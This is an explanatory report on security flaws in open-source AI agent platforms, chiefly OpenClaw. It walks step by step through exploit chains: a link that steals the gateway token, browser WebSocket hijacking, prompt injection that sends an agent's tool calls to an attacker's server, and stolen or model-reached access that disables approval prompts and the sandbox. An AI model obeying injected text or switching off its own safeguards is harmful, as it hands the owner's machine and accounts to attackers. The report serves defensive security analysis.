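# Security failures in open-source AI agent platforms and how chained vulnerabilities compound

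## How open-source AI agents run tools and what they are allowed to do

An AI agent platform is software that connects a large language model to tools, credentials and communication channels, and turns some of the model's output into commands that it runs. This lets an agent delete a file, send an e-mail or start a program, while a plain chatbot can only answer with text. Many popular platforms are open source, so anyone can read the code, change it and run it on their own machine. In 2025 and 2026, security researchers found flaws in one after another of them. In several cases, multiple flaws, many of them moderate on their own, combined to give an attacker control of the agent or the whole machine.

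OpenClaw, the best known of these platforms, is a personal assistant that people run on their own computers and talk to through ordinary chat apps.

### From weekend project to OpenClaw 2.0

OpenClaw began in November 2025 as a weekend project by the developer Peter Steinberger. In his post announcing the name OpenClaw, Steinberger recalled that the project started as "WhatsApp Relay" and then became Clawd, a pun on Anthropic's model Claude. He released the software as Clawdbot. After Anthropic's lawyers asked for a different name, he renamed it Moltbot in January 2026, then OpenClaw on January 29. Anyone looking up the early security reports needs to search for Clawdbot, Moltbot and OpenClaw.

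OpenClaw grew very fast. Steinberger counted 100,000 stars on GitHub, a code-sharing site where users star projects they like, and 2 million visitors in one week. *A Security Analysis of the OpenClaw AI Agent Framework* (Suwansathit, Zhang and Gu, 2026) reports more than 200,000 stars within weeks of the January relaunch, and *Security of OpenClaw Agents* (Wang, Ba and colleagues, 2026) reports more than 330,000. *OpenClaw went viral. Meet the maintainers building and securing it* (Cochran, 2026), a post on GitHub's own blog, calls it the fastest-growing project in the site's history. Stars measure attention and don't show how many installations are running. The attention brought security researchers when the project had no mature process for handling their reports, and by mid-April 2026, 470 advisories (published notices of vulnerabilities) had been issued against OpenClaw.

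In February 2026 Steinberger joined OpenAI and announced a plan to hand the project to an independent foundation, as Willison (2026) noted at the time. Public interest peaked in March. At the end of August came a second major version, which Franzen (2026), in *OpenClaw 2.0 is here, ushering in the era of 'multiplayer' AI coding*, described as a move from a personal tool towards something a company could deploy for its staff: shared sessions, roles with different permissions, stronger sandboxing, better handling of secrets. The older assumption of one trusted owner is still there underneath. In OpenClaw's *Security trust model*, the maintainers support one trust boundary per installation, meaning a single operator or a team whose members trust each other. (A trust boundary is a point where data or requests pass between parties with different authority and where something ought to check them.)

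### One request, from message to action

Suppose the owner sends the agent a Telegram message asking it to read a supplier's web page and save the new prices in a file on the owner's computer.

The message first reaches a channel adapter, the part of OpenClaw that handles one messaging service. As Suwansathit and colleagues describe the design, the adapter checks the sender against a list of permitted contacts, identifies the conversation and hands the message to the gateway, the centre of the system. The gateway authenticates connections, queues messages so that two in the same conversation do not collide, holds requests awaiting the owner's approval, and passes commands between the other parts.

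A program can authenticate to the gateway with a bearer token, a secret string that gives access to anyone who presents it. Someone who steals a copy can do whatever the owner can, unless the system requires something more. OpenClaw also requires programs elsewhere on the network to pair their device with the gateway, but programs on the gateway's own machine can make internal requests with the shared token alone.

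Next, the agent runtime, which runs the conversation with the model, assembles the model's context, meaning everything the model will read before it answers. OpenClaw's *Agent loop* lists a base prompt, text from skills, a set of start-up files and any settings for that run. The context also includes earlier conversation. A skill is an add-on package of instructions, sometimes with code, that an agent loads to gain an ability. The runtime treats a skill's text as coming from a trusted source. It then sends the full context to the model, which may be a commercial service or run locally.

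The model returns either a reply for the user or a tool call, which is a structured request for the platform to run a particular function with particular arguments. The model doesn't run anything itself. For the price request, the first tool call would be to fetch the supplier's page. OpenClaw checks that the arguments have the right form, but this check doesn't assess whether the action is a good idea.

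That question falls to the policy checks. OpenClaw's *Policy as code* separates them into distinct decisions:

1. Tool policy settles which tools the agent has at all. If one rule permits a tool and another denies it, the denial wins.
2. Placement settles where a command runs: in a sandbox (a restricted environment meant to keep a program away from the rest of the machine), on the host (the machine on which the platform itself runs), or on a "node", another device the owner has paired with the gateway.
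3. Approval settles whether somebody must first say yes. Where the settings require it, the platform records the exact command, its working folder, its environment and the contents of the files it names, and refuses to run it if any of these change after the approval. If there is no screen on which to show the approval prompt, the default answer is no.

Tool policy allows or blocks tools by name, regardless of their effects, as the maintainers point out. If an owner blocks the file-writing tool but leaves the shell tool on, the agent can still write files with shell commands. The sandbox is meant to limit what those commands can affect.

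OpenClaw handles simple jobs, such as fetching a page, inside its own process. It sends shell commands meant for the host back through the gateway to a separate process that executes them. When sandboxing is on, a command runs by default in a Docker container, which has its own file system and no network connection unless the owner adds one. Without sandboxing, the command runs directly on the host with full access to files and processes.

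The result of the tool call goes back into the context, and the model decides what to do next. In the example, it would read the page, make a second tool call to write the file, and then compose a reply. Returning results this way matters for security because a stranger wrote the page, and its text now sits in the same context as the owner's request.

### What owners let the agent do

People use OpenClaw to send e-mail, summarise their inboxes, manage calendars, and book and check into flights, according to Scientific American's *OpenClaw*. When the agent cannot do something, giving it better tools often solves the problem, so its permissions tend to grow with use. *Security, Privacy, and Ethical Risks in OpenClaw* (Jin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes more elaborate uses. In one, an agent turns its user's recent conversations, for instance on Slack or WhatsApp, into a to-do list and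 may then work through it by scheduling meetings and sending follow-ups. In another, an agent sets up a technical experiment by finding code, preparing data and generating scripts. All of this requires standing access to the user's accounts, logged-in browser sessions and the command line.

The default settings are generous too. OpenClaw's *Exec approvals* describes five modes for commands on the host:

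| Mode | What happens when the model requests a command on the host |
|---|---|
| deny | The platform blocks it |
| allowlist | It runs only if it matches a list of permitted commands |
| ask | It runs if it matches the list; otherwise the platform asks the owner |
| auto | It runs if it matches the list; otherwise a reviewer allows it once, refuses it or passes it to a human |
| full | It runs without an ordinary approval prompt |

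The default on the host is "full", although OpenClaw's *Permission modes* recommends "auto" for coding agents. The maintainers defend "full" as a deliberate choice for a single trusted operator. Their argument has some merit, because an assistant that stops for permission at every command is of little use to an owner who is away and messaging it from a phone.

Sandboxing is optional. According to OpenClaw's *Sandboxing* documentation from before version 2.0, it was off by default, the gateway always stayed outside the sandbox, and the owner could exempt particular tools. The maintainers called it "not a perfect security boundary". With both defaults in place, a shell command generated by the model ran on the owner's machine before any human had seen it.

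Anyone who can message an agent with tools can use the permissions its owner has given it. By default, an agent running outside a sandbox can read the conversations of every other agent on the same gateway, including those of other users. OpenClaw's maintainers advise people who do not trust each other to use separate gateways, ideally on separate machines.

### Other kinds of platform

OpenClaw is a ready-made assistant that its owner installs, connects to accounts and talks to. Langflow and Flowise are visual workflow builders. Their users connect boxes for models, databases and tools in a browser, and the software runs the resulting workflow. These builders usually run on a server, often one that other people can reach over the network, and they store the passwords and keys that the workflows use. An attacker who gets into such a server may find credentials for several other systems.

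LangGraph and CrewAI are libraries that programmers use to build applications, and end users don't normally see them. LangGraph represents an agent as a graph of steps and can save the agent's state between them. CrewAI lets a developer set up several agents with different roles. A flaw in either library is present in every application that uses the affected part, and the people running those applications may not know that they include the library.

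Paperclip and Ruflo are orchestrators, which assign work to many agents. Paperclip organizes agents like a company's staff, with tasks and budgets, and Ruflo coordinates groups of coding agents. Someone who controls an orchestrator may be able to control all the agents under it.

The types overlap and share some infrastructure. Many platforms use outside tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting agents to separate tool servers, so a weakness in one server can affect users of quite different products.

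### The confused deputy

Lending authority to a program can create what computer security calls the confused deputy problem. In 1988 the programmer Norm Hardy described a compiler (a program that turns source code into something a computer can run) that had permission to write to a system folder because it kept usage statistics there. Users could tell the compiler where to save its debugging output, and one of them gave the name of the billing file, which was in the same folder. The compiler overwrote the file, even though the user had no right to change it. Hardy called the compiler a confused deputy because it held authority from one party, took instructions from another, and could not tell which of the two a given action was for.

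Like a compiler, an agent platform acts on a user's behalf, but it has far more authority and takes its instructions in ordinary language. Suwansathit and colleagues observe that in conventional software the code determines the behaviour, so an attacker who cannot change the code has to look for errors in how it handles input. In an agent framework, they write, "the model's output is itself a control signal". An attacker who can influence what the model reads may be able to influence its output, which can start a program. Anything that enters the context, including messages, web pages, documents, skills and the output of other tools, is therefore a possible means of attack.

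Prompt injection exploits this. An attacker places text in content the model reads so that the model follows the attacker's instructions. Wang and colleagues give the example of an agent summarising a web page that contains hidden instructions to disclose information from its context or change the task. The model receives the owner's request and the page in the same context, and nothing reliably separates instructions from material to work on. In the post announcing the OpenClaw name, Steinberger called prompt injection an unsolved problem for the whole industry and recommended strong models as a partial remedy. Jin and colleagues distinguish threats to the agent from threats through it. A hostile web page attacks the agent first, but the damage falls on the owner's files and accounts, or on the people the agent writes to.

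In their design advice, OpenClaw's maintainers write that most failures come down to "someone messaged the bot and the bot did what they asked". They advise owners to decide first who may talk to the agent, then where it may act, and finally to assume that the model can be manipulated and to limit the damage this can do. The defence therefore rests mainly on these restrictions, which is why the maintainers count a successful prompt injection as a vulnerability only if it gets past a policy, a login or a sandbox.

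The number of flaws an attacker needs depends on the agent's settings. If the agent can run any command on the host without asking, a single successful prompt injection can be enough. A sandbox, a short list of allowed tools and approval prompts add barriers, and the attacker may need a separate flaw to get past each one.

### How small flaws make a chain

The worst common outcome is remote code execution (RCE), an attacker's ability to run code of their choice on a machine from a distance. Because owners install agent platforms to run code remotely, the term applies here only when someone without the right to run code can do so.

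When researchers report a flaw, it may receive a CVE, an identifier in the public catalogue of known vulnerabilities that lets people refer to it unambiguously. It may also get a score from 0 to 10 on the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), based on factors such as whether an attacker needs an account, whether a user has to click on something, and how much harm follows. Scores from 4.0 are medium ("moderate" on GitHub), from 7.0 high, and from 9.0 critical. CVSS was designed mainly for individual vulnerabilities, which is a weakness when attackers use several together.

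An exploit chain is an attack in which each flaw creates a condition that the next one needs. For example, a hypothetical platform might let its agent save notes in its work folder without asking, because a text file does nothing on its own. The platform might also load any add-on it finds in that folder each time it starts, because only the owner should be putting add-ons there. A reviewer who looked at either feature alone could reasonably approve it.

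Suppose the agent reads a web page with hidden text that tells it to save a "note" in the add-on folder, under a name the add-on loader will recognise. The agent saves it, and at the next restart the platform runs the note as a program with the owner's permissions. Whoever wrote the web page then has remote code execution. The attack works because the loader is designed as if only the owner could put files in that folder, when the note-taking feature lets the agent write there too. An approval prompt before any write to the folder could break the chain, provided the owner read it. So could a loader that ran only add-ons the owner had approved. Blocking only the file name used in the attack would do little, because the loader would still run other files in the folder.

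## OpenClaw, January 2026: from one web page to commands on the user's computer

Until the end of January 2026, people who ran OpenClaw on their own computers could lose control of those computers by opening a single web page. They did not have to type or approve anything, and the attack worked even if their gateway refused connections from other machines. The fullest account of the flaw, CVE-2026-25253, is depthfirst's *1-Click RCE To Steal Your OpenClaw Data and Keys (CVE-2026-25253)* (2026). depthfirst is a security company that sells a tool for finding flaws in code, so it had a commercial reason to play up the flaw, but OpenClaw's own advisory confirms the main steps of the attack.

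### How the control page gave away its token

OpenClaw has a control page, which the owner opens in a browser to talk to the agent and change its settings. The page needs the gateway's address and bearer token, and it keeps both in the browser's storage once the owner has logged in.

The depthfirst scanner connected three behaviours, each in a different file of the page's code:

1. The page accepted a gateway address from the link that opened it, and saved that address over the old one.
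2. It connected to the gateway as soon as it had loaded its settings.
3. It sent the stored token at the start of the connection, because a gateway needs the token to recognise the owner.

According to depthfirst, each of these was safe in isolation. Connecting at once and sending the token are both harmless if the owner chose the address, but anyone can write a link. If a link named an attacker's server as the gateway, the page connected to that server, which only had to listen, and sent it the token for the owner's real gateway.

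Branquinho (2026), in *One-click RCE on OpenClaw in under 2 hours*, judged the first behaviour more harshly. Branquinho works for Ethiack, a security company that found the same flaw independently, and classed saving the address as cross-site request forgery, in which an outside page changes something in a user's application without the user's consent. On this view, the link handling was already a flaw, and the token made it serious.

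The theft worked on anyone who opened the link in a browser where they had logged in to the control page. If their gateway was reachable from the internet, the attacker could use the token to log in straight away, read their messages and stored keys, and act in their name.

The depthfirst researcher listed three limits on this simple version of the attack. It did not work against a gateway running only on the owner's machine, which is how most people run OpenClaw; it did not get past the sandbox or the approval prompts; and it did not let the attacker run arbitrary commands. The attacker needed a second flaw to overcome the first limit, but could overcome the other two with the stolen token.

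### Why a local gateway was still within reach

By default the gateway listens only on the loopback address, which only programs on the same machine can reach. An attacker on another machine who has stolen a valid token therefore can't connect to it directly. But the user's browser is on the same machine, and it runs code from any page the user opens.

Browsers normally restrict that code with the same-origin policy. A page's origin is its combination of protocol, host name and port. The policy prevents a script from one origin from reading responses from another, unless the other server has opted in. A script on a stranger's site therefore cannot read replies from an ordinary web server on the user's computer.

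The OpenClaw gateway uses WebSocket, a type of connection that stays open so that both sides can send messages at any time. Luz (2026), in *Your Browser Is a Backdoor to Your AI Agent*, explains that the browser sends the page's origin in the web request that opens a WebSocket connection, but does not apply the same-origin policy to the connection. The server has to check the origin and reject connections it does not want. In January the gateway did not check the origin and accepted connections from scripts on any site.

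Security researchers call an attack through this gap cross-site WebSocket hijacking. In its classic form, the browser automatically attaches the user's login cookie, so the missing check is enough for the attack to succeed. OpenClaw's gateway required a token instead, so a page from another site could open a connection but could not log in. An attacker could use that connection to reach the gateway and the stolen token to log in, but either flaw alone was of little use against a local installation.

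In the full attack, the malicious page used two browser windows. One loaded the user's control page through the doctored link, which sent the token to the attacker's server. A script in the other window took the token and connected to the gateway on the user's machine. According to depthfirst, the attack took milliseconds.

Browser makers had begun to close this gap, but unevenly. According to Luz, Chrome and Edge had started asking permission when a public page requested something from the local machine, but not when it opened a WebSocket connection. Firefox's prompt did cover WebSockets, but by default only for people who had set tracking protection to strict. Safari blocked the connection because it does not let an encrypted page open an unencrypted WebSocket, even to the same computer.

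### Safeguards that the token could switch off

The depthfirst researcher used the stolen token to get out of OpenClaw's sandbox, without the sandbox flaw an attacker would normally need. Owners manage the sandbox and the approval prompts through the gateway, and the token carried the owner's permissions for administration and approvals, so the gateway treated the researcher's three requests as valid. The first stopped the agent from asking before it ran dangerous commands, the second moved commands out of the Docker container and onto the host, and the third ran a command of the researcher's choice.

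On some machines, the attack could have taken even fewer steps. According to depthfirst, OpenClaw asked by default before running dangerous commands, but the project's later documentation lists "full", which has no ordinary approval prompt, as the default on the host. With that setting and no sandbox, an attacker would not have needed to disable prompts or sandboxing first.

Branquinho's version, the Ethiack exploit, logged in and then sent the agent a chat message asking it to run commands. This step works only if the model complies and the owner's restrictions allow the commands, whereas depthfirst's version bypasses the model completely.

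The approval prompts and the sandbox protect against what depthfirst calls "agent-side threats", such as a model that follows hostile text, but not against a person with the owner's credentials. The owner needs to be able to change the settings, including from another device. The weakness was that the same secret allowed both everyday use and the removal of the safeguards. If loosening them had required a separate credential or physical access to the machine, the thief would still have had the owner's messages and accounts, but the existing restrictions would still have applied to commands.

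According to Luz, anyone holding an administrator's credential in the February version could read the full history of any conversation, send messages through the owner's Telegram or Slack connection, rewrite the files that hold the agent's memory, install skills, approve new devices and schedule recurring jobs. The University of Toronto's *OpenClaw vulnerability notification* (2026) advised users who had visited untrusted sites to replace their tokens, and told everyone to check their logs for unauthorised settings changes and commands. Both steps are necessary because replacing a token locks out a thief who holds the old one but does not remove a job the thief has already scheduled.

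### A second route, starting from a tool call

Suwansathit and colleagues describe another way to reach the same result, starting from the agent instead of the browser. They reconstructed it by comparing OpenClaw's code before and after several fixes in February.

Some of the agent's tools contact the gateway, and a tool call could specify any address for it. The code for sending outbound messages allowed the same. Suppose the agent reads a web page containing a prompt injection, and the model responds with a tool call that names the attacker's server as the gateway. OpenClaw connects to that server and sends its token in the opening message. The attacker can then use the token to log in to the real gateway as an operator.

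The remaining flaw was in `node.invoke`, the function the gateway uses to forward commands to the process that executes them. It would forward commands that run programs, as well as commands that read and replace the approval settings. An attacker with the token could add any program to the permitted list, then run it on the host without triggering a prompt.

Suwansathit and colleagues trace the chain to three misplaced assumptions. The messaging code treated the address as coming from a trusted caller. The tool code relied on callers to name only safe hosts but did not enforce this. `node.invoke` treated permission to run commands as permission to change the rules for running them. The researchers consider each assumption reasonable when no one is attacking the system.

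Although they present the flaws as three stages, an attacker needs only two steps, stealing the token and then rewriting the approval settings, because either of the two address flaws is enough to steal the token. Both address flaws repeat the control page's mistake of sending the token to an address that somebody else supplied, which the January patch had corrected only in the control page.

The evidence for this route is weaker than for the first. Suwansathit and colleagues call it "unauthenticated", meaning the attacker needs no login. OpenClaw's maintainers disagree in their advisory on the address flaw, republished in the OSV vulnerability database as *GHSA-g6q9-8fvw-f7rf* (2026). They write that this is "not a drive-by issue" and that an attacker must be able to trigger the relevant tool calls, which in typical setups only authenticated operators and trusted automation can do. Prompt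 injection partly reconciles the two accounts, since it lets a stranger influence a tool call without logging in, but the hostile text still has to reach an agent that has the tool, and the model has to follow it. The maintainers also describe milder consequences, mainly failed connections and some probing of the internal network, and do not mention a stolen token.

Suwansathit and colleagues' account also leaves a gap between the theft of the token and the attacker's login, because someone on another machine cannot log in to a gateway that listens only locally. As described, the route works only against gateways that the attacker can reach over a network. Against the others, the attacker would need something more, such as the browser method from the first route.

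The advisories also do not fully match the paper's account. Suwansathit and colleagues describe three advisories of moderate or high severity, but cite only two. One is the control page's advisory, which concerns a different part of the code. The other, GitLab's *GHSA-gv46-4xfq-jv58* (2026), describes a neighbouring flaw in `node.invoke` that let a logged-in attacker skip the approval step by adding internal control fields to a request. This flaw would work equally well as the second half of the chain, so the mix-up does not undermine the account of how the flaws combine. It does weaken the claim that no single part looked alarming, because VulnCheck's *OpenClaw < 2026.2.14* rates this flaw 9.4 (critical).

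### What the fixes changed

In version 2026.1.29, the control page asks the user to confirm a new gateway address before it connects. This blocks the first route, because the token stays in the browser unless the user agrees. However, the fix relies on users noticing an unfamiliar address in a dialog box, possibly just after clicking a link they trusted. A stricter rule would have been never to send a token saved for one gateway to a different address.

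Other changes would have helped less. A thorough origin check would have protected gateways that listen only locally, but not those open to the internet, which an attacker can connect to directly. Separate credentials for the safeguards would have reduced the damage but would not have prevented the theft.

Version 2026.2.14 brought the decisive fix for the second route. A tool may now specify only the local gateway, on its configured port, or the remote gateway in the owner's settings. The messaging code ignores any address supplied by the agent and uses the configured one. These two changes prevent the token from being sent to any other address, without relying on anyone's judgement.

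The fix to `node.invoke` was narrower. OpenClaw's *fix(gateway): block node.invoke exec approvals* stops the function from forwarding requests to read or change the approval settings. The developers tested the fix using a client with only write permission, so the flaw had let a client with limited rights rewrite the approval rules. But the new error message directs callers to a separate function for those settings, which Luz lists as open to administrators. A thief with a full administrator's token could have used that function instead.

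OpenClaw's developers mostly repaired individual functions, and related problems kept appearing. Suwansathit and colleagues recommend a more general remedy, in which changing the approval policy requires a separate protocol with a higher level of trust, and a single checkpoint checks the whole request, from the tool call to the shell command.

By late February the gateway did check origins, but Luz found that it did so only for connections that identified themselves as the control page or the web chat. A script on a hostile page could identify itself as the command-line program and skip the check. For connections from the same machine, the gateway also approved new devices without asking and did not limit wrong passwords. Luz's team managed more than 300 guesses a second from a browser, enough to try 10,000 common passwords in about half a minute. A web page could therefore take over a gateway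 that had a weak password, without a stolen token. Luz's employer, Oasis Security, sells access controls for agents, but its report was specific enough for the maintainers to confirm the problem and fix it in version 2026.2.25, less than 24 hours later.

A flaw in how OpenClaw handled the token followed in March. According to GitLab's *GHSA-rchv-x836-w7xp* (2026), the Mac app put the gateway token and password in the control page's web address, and the page then saved the token in persistent browser storage that scripts could read. The January attack took its token from this same storage.

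In April, the problem of safeguards that the wrong party can switch off came up again, and this time that party was the model. OpenClaw has a tool that lets an agent change the gateway's settings, and a guard is supposed to stop the model from changing sensitive ones. GitLab's *GHSA-7jm2-g593-4qrc* (2026) lists settings that the guard missed, including sandbox policy and gateway authentication. A prompt-injected model could change them permanently if it had access to the tool, which was meant only for owners. The maintainers rated the flaw medium severity.

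Ten days later they published another advisory on the same guard, OSV's *GHSA-cwj3-vqpp-pmxr* (2026), with a score of 8.8. The guard used a hand-written list of forbidden settings, and the developers had added settings to the software faster than to the list. If the guard had used a list of permitted settings, failing to update it would have blocked a harmless change instead of allowing a dangerous one.

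### Discovery, severity and evidence of attacks

Ethiack found the flaw with an automated tester called Hackian. On January 26, the company gave Hackian the address of a running OpenClaw installation, and by Branquinho's timeline it confirmed the token theft in about an hour and 40 minutes. Ethiack reported the flaw that evening and submitted a proposed fix the next day at the maintainers' request. A fix entered the main code on the evening of January 28. The depthfirst researcher reported the same bug and later learned that someone else had too. Depthfirst's software had read the source code and Hackian had probed a live installation, so attackers with similar tools could probably have found the flaw as well.

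OpenClaw version 2026.1.29 was released on January 30, according to The Hacker News' *OpenClaw Bug Enables One-Click Remote Code Execution via Malicious Link* (2026). All earlier versions are vulnerable. The CVE entry followed on February 1 and the project's advisory on February 2 (OSV's *GHSA-g8p2-7wf7-98mq*, 2026).

The flaw's CVSS score is 8.8, just short of critical. The assessors gave it the worst rating for confidentiality, integrity and availability, and noted that the attack works over a network, is easy to carry out and needs no account. The score would be 9.8 if the attack didn't require the victim to visit a page. The short description in the CVE entry covers only the control page and its token. It omits the gateway's failure to check origins, which exposed the many owners with local installations.

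It is unclear whether anyone used the flaw against real victims. According to GCVE (2026), a public vulnerability database, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) assessed the flaw on February 3 and found demonstration code but no attacks. CISA also judged that attackers could not easily automate the attack. A day later, the University of Toronto's team knew of no confirmed widespread exploitation.

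On February 19 the security company Flare claimed the opposite. Its report, *Widespread OpenClaw Exploitation by Multiple Threat Groups* (Cheek, 2026), listed CVE-2026-25253 among the methods criminals were using. But the campaign Cheek linked to this CVE spread malicious skills with instructions for users to download and run malware themselves. That attack doesn't need the control page or a stolen token, so the report is poor evidence that anyone exploited this flaw.

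VulnCheck added the CVE to its commercial list of exploited vulnerabilities on the same day, according to Exploit Intel's *CVE-2026-25253* (2026), and may have relied on Flare's report. Exploit Intel also counts four working demonstrations in public code repositories, including Ethiack's, so attackers did not have to write their own. A statistical forecast put the chance of exploitation within 30 days at 0.09% in Exploit Intel's entry and 24% in GCVE's for October 11, 2026. These forecasts do not show whether attacks occurred, and none of these sources identifies a victim.

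## The 470 OpenClaw advisories: where the flaws lie and why they recur

The January token theft exploited one of hundreds of flaws in OpenClaw. Suwansathit and colleagues, who reconstructed the attack that starts from a tool call, also sorted all 470 security advisories on OpenClaw from January 31 to April 15, 2026. They conclude that the flaws arise because OpenClaw determines whom and what to trust in many separate places, with no single rule covering them all. If they are right, fixing flaws one at a time will leave similar ones behind. The evidence for a common cause is good for the gateway and the messaging channels, which account for about half the advisories, and weaker elsewhere.

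### How the advisories divide

The researchers assigned each advisory to one of ten attack surfaces, or places where an attacker can interact with the system. They then identified the stages of an attack in which each surface is useful. Most of the stages come from MITRE ATT&CK, a widely used catalogue of attackers' methods. The researchers added one, "context manipulation", for attacks that change what the model reads to make it issue the tool call the attacker wants. For selected advisories, they compared the code before and after the fix.

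The advisories came in three waves. A coordinated audit produced 73 by February 16. Another 150 followed between February 17 and 28, while the developers were still merging fixes for the first wave. The remaining 247 appeared between March 1 and April 15, as more researchers joined and the project got better at handling their reports.

| Attack surface | What it covers | February count (of 190) | April count (of 470) |
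|---|---|---|---|
| Gateway | Connections, logins and permissions | 40 (21.1%) | 121 (25.7%) |
| Channels | Messages from chat and phone services | 35 (18.4%) | 119 (25.3%) |
| Command policy | Rules on which shell commands may run | 46 (24.2%) | 77 (16.4%) |
| Tool dispatch | Tools for files, browsers and commands | 40 (21.1%) | 69 (14.7%) |
| Container boundary | The Docker sandbox | 17 (8.9%) | 39 (8.3%) |
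| Plugins and skills | Add-ons and their installation | 7 (3.7%) | 28 (6.0%) |
| Agent context | Everything the model reads | 5 (2.6%) | 11 (2.3%) |
| Host system | The owner's files, shell and network | 0 | 3 (0.6%) |
| Model provider | Exchanges with the model service | 0 | 2 (0.4%) |
| Agent to agent | Messages between agents | 0 | 1 (0.2%) |

The paper presents its detailed analysis as covering all 470 advisories, but its figures come from the February count of 190. That count is larger than the first wave and smaller than the first two waves combined, so the cut-off was probably in late February. By April, the gateway had the most advisories and also the most serious ones, with 7 rated critical and 47 rated high.

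Some of the sorting depends on judgement. For example, an advisory on messages between agents came out on February 18, but the row for such messages is empty for February. The researchers do not report whether a second person sorted the advisories the same way.

### Names that anyone can change

Each channel adapter checks senders against an allowlist, the owner's list of permitted contacts. Most services give every account a permanent ID and a name that the user can change. In 13 of the February count's 35 channel advisories, the adapter accepted the changeable name as proof of identity.

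OpenClaw's adapter for the chat service Nextcloud Talk accepted a sender if either their account ID or their display name matched an entry on the owner's list of permitted users. If the owner had permitted the account with the ID "alice", any other user could change their display name to "alice" and give the agent orders. The developers had meant name matching as a convenience, and an automated test confirmed that it worked. To fix the flaw, they only had to delete the display name comparison.

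Telegram accounts have a permanent number and, optionally, a username, which someone else can claim if the user gives it up. The Telegram adapter accepted either as identification until a fix limited it to numbers. The developers kept the old username test but changed its expected result from acceptance to rejection.

They also extended OpenClaw's repair tool to replace the usernames already on owners' lists with account numbers, which it looks up through Telegram. But if a username had already passed to someone else, the lookup would return the new holder's number, and an owner who did not check the result would make that stranger's access permanent.

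OSV's *Nextcloud Talk allowlist bypass via actor.name display name spoofing* (2026) gives that flaw a score of 9.3 (critical), while OSV's *OpenClaw Telegram allowlist authorization accepted mutable usernames* (2026) gives a score of 6.9 (moderate). The Nextcloud flaw is easier to exploit, because an attacker can copy a display name at any time but has to wait for a Telegram username to become free. However, both flaws are rated equally easy to exploit. The scores differ only because of the assumed harm, even though both flaws let a stranger give the agent orders. The Nextcloud score also doesn't reflect that the flaw affected only owners who had installed an optional plugin.

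The error recurred repeatedly. OSV's *CVE-2026-28471* (2026) describes it in the adapter for Matrix, a chat network of many independent servers. The adapter accepted a display name, or the first part of an ID without the server's name, as identification, so an "alice" on any server could pass for the permitted one. The developers fixed this in version 2026.2.2. In March, OSV's *OpenClaw's Zalouser allowlist authorization matched mutable group names by default* (2026) reported a variant in which the adapter for the messaging app Zalo identified groups by names that could be changed.

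Then an analyst turned OpenClaw's past advisories into automated search rules and found five more cases, in the Slack, Discord, Matrix, Zalo and Microsoft Teams adapters, as The Hacker News (2026) reported in June. All five occurred because OpenClaw looked up the people on each allowlist by display name when it started up. Advisories from June and July describe the same kind of error in Discord, Slack and Matrix. Discord and Matrix had each had an advisory of this kind in February. In Matrix, at least, the developers had apparently corrected the check on incoming messages but not the start-up code.

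Suwansathit and colleagues recommend requiring every adapter to identify senders with a single shared function, which they argue would have prevented all 13 of the February flaws. The later cases suggest that any other code that interprets the allowlist must use the function too.

### Messages of unknown origin

Ten more of the February channel advisories concern webhooks. A webhook is a web address to which a chat or phone service sends each new message. Anyone who learns the address can send a forged message. Many services therefore attach a signature, which is a code computed from the message and a secret shared only with the receiver. The receiver repeats the calculation and rejects the message if the codes differ.

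Several OpenClaw adapters skipped this step. Of the two for phone services, the Telnyx adapter lacked the check, and the Twilio adapter made an exception for requests that seemed to come from the same machine. Many owners put a proxy in front of the gateway, and a proxy on the same machine makes internet traffic look local, so the exception could switch off the check for everyone. The developers knew about the exception, which the documentation described as "less secure", and later removed it.

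OpenClaw also failed to record where messages between agents came from. One agent can send instructions to another agent's session. Model services expect a conversation to alternate between a "user" and an "assistant", so OpenClaw stored these instructions as if a user had typed them. According to CIRCL's *OpenClaw inter-session prompts could be treated as direct user instructions* (2026), nothing in the record distinguished them from real user messages. An attacker who had manipulated one agent could therefore give orders to any other agent that agent could message. The software that builds the agent's long-term memory could also save those orders and later replay them as the user's own.

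Since version 2026.2.13, OpenClaw has attached a record of origin to each such message. The memory software now skips messages from other agents. The model still receives these messages in the user's role, because the model services require it, but with a short note identifying their source. The note helps only if it affects how the model treats the message.

Four other advisories describe how OpenClaw put outside text, including Slack channel descriptions and folder names, into the model's context as plain information. Anyone who could set that text could write instructions in it. Suwansathit and colleagues propose labelling every piece of text in the context with its origin and making permission for a tool call depend on the label. But a model draws on its whole context at once, and they do not explain how the platform would work out which text led to a particular tool call.

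### Several routes to one action

A common error in the gateway is to protect an action on one route but leave it open on another. Only an administrator could reset a session directly, but a client with only write permission could do it by sending the reset command as a chat message, according to GitLab's *OpenClaw Gateway `operator.write` can reach admin-only session reset via `chat.send` `/reset`* (2026). OSV's advisory on a web route for stopping sessions describes a similar flaw, in which the route accepted any request with a valid token without checking what the holder was allowed to do.

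The developers fixed one route without searching for the others. They had already repaired two owner-only chat commands that other permitted senders could use. Corgea's copy of a later advisory describes the same gap in a third command, which changes how the agent delivers its replies. OSV rates that flaw medium, since it does little damage alone. In July, GitLab listed another flaw that let someone bypass the command allowlist by pressing a button in a Telegram message.

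### Filters that read commands as text

When an owner sets a list of permitted commands, a filter checks the text of each command against it. But the shell, the program that carries out commands, interprets that text before running anything. It can join pieces of the text, replace some with others and start further programs, so the filter is reliable only if it predicts all of this correctly.

Between February 22 and 24, the developers patched three ways around OpenClaw's filter, treating each as a separate bug. In each case the filter had misjudged what a command would do, such as which program it would run. One fix required a new module because the original design could not handle that kind of command. Suwansathit and colleagues argue that a longer list of forbidden commands would not solve the problem. They suggest refusing any command that the filter cannot fully interpret, or bypassing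 the shell and passing the program and its arguments directly to the operating system. With the second option, the filter no longer has to predict how the shell will interpret a command, but many useful commands depend on shell features, and a permitted program may still be able to start others.

The security company Adversa AI surveyed 11 popular open-source agents and found the same weakness, which it named GuardFall, in 10 of them, according to SC Media's *Shell injection flaw found in 10 of 11 open-source AI agents* (2026). OpenClaw was not one of the 11, according to the list in Paganini's *GuardFall Flaw Hits 10 of 11 Popular Open-Source AI Agents* (2026).

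### How far scattered checks explain the flaws

The repeated errors in the adapters and the gateway support Suwansathit and colleagues' argument for a single checkpoint. If the errors had been isolated, fixing one should usually have solved the problem, but the same mistake appeared again in neighbouring code.

*Local LLM Agents as Vulnerable Runtimes* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) provides partly independent evidence that later OpenClaw flaws tended to resemble earlier ones. The researchers collected 602 OpenClaw advisories up to May 15 and found usable code for 446. They wrote search rules for two code-scanning tools based on the 229 published before April, then tested the rules on the 217 published later. The tools detected 67% and 75% of the later flaws with these rules, compared with 22% and 14% with their standard rules.

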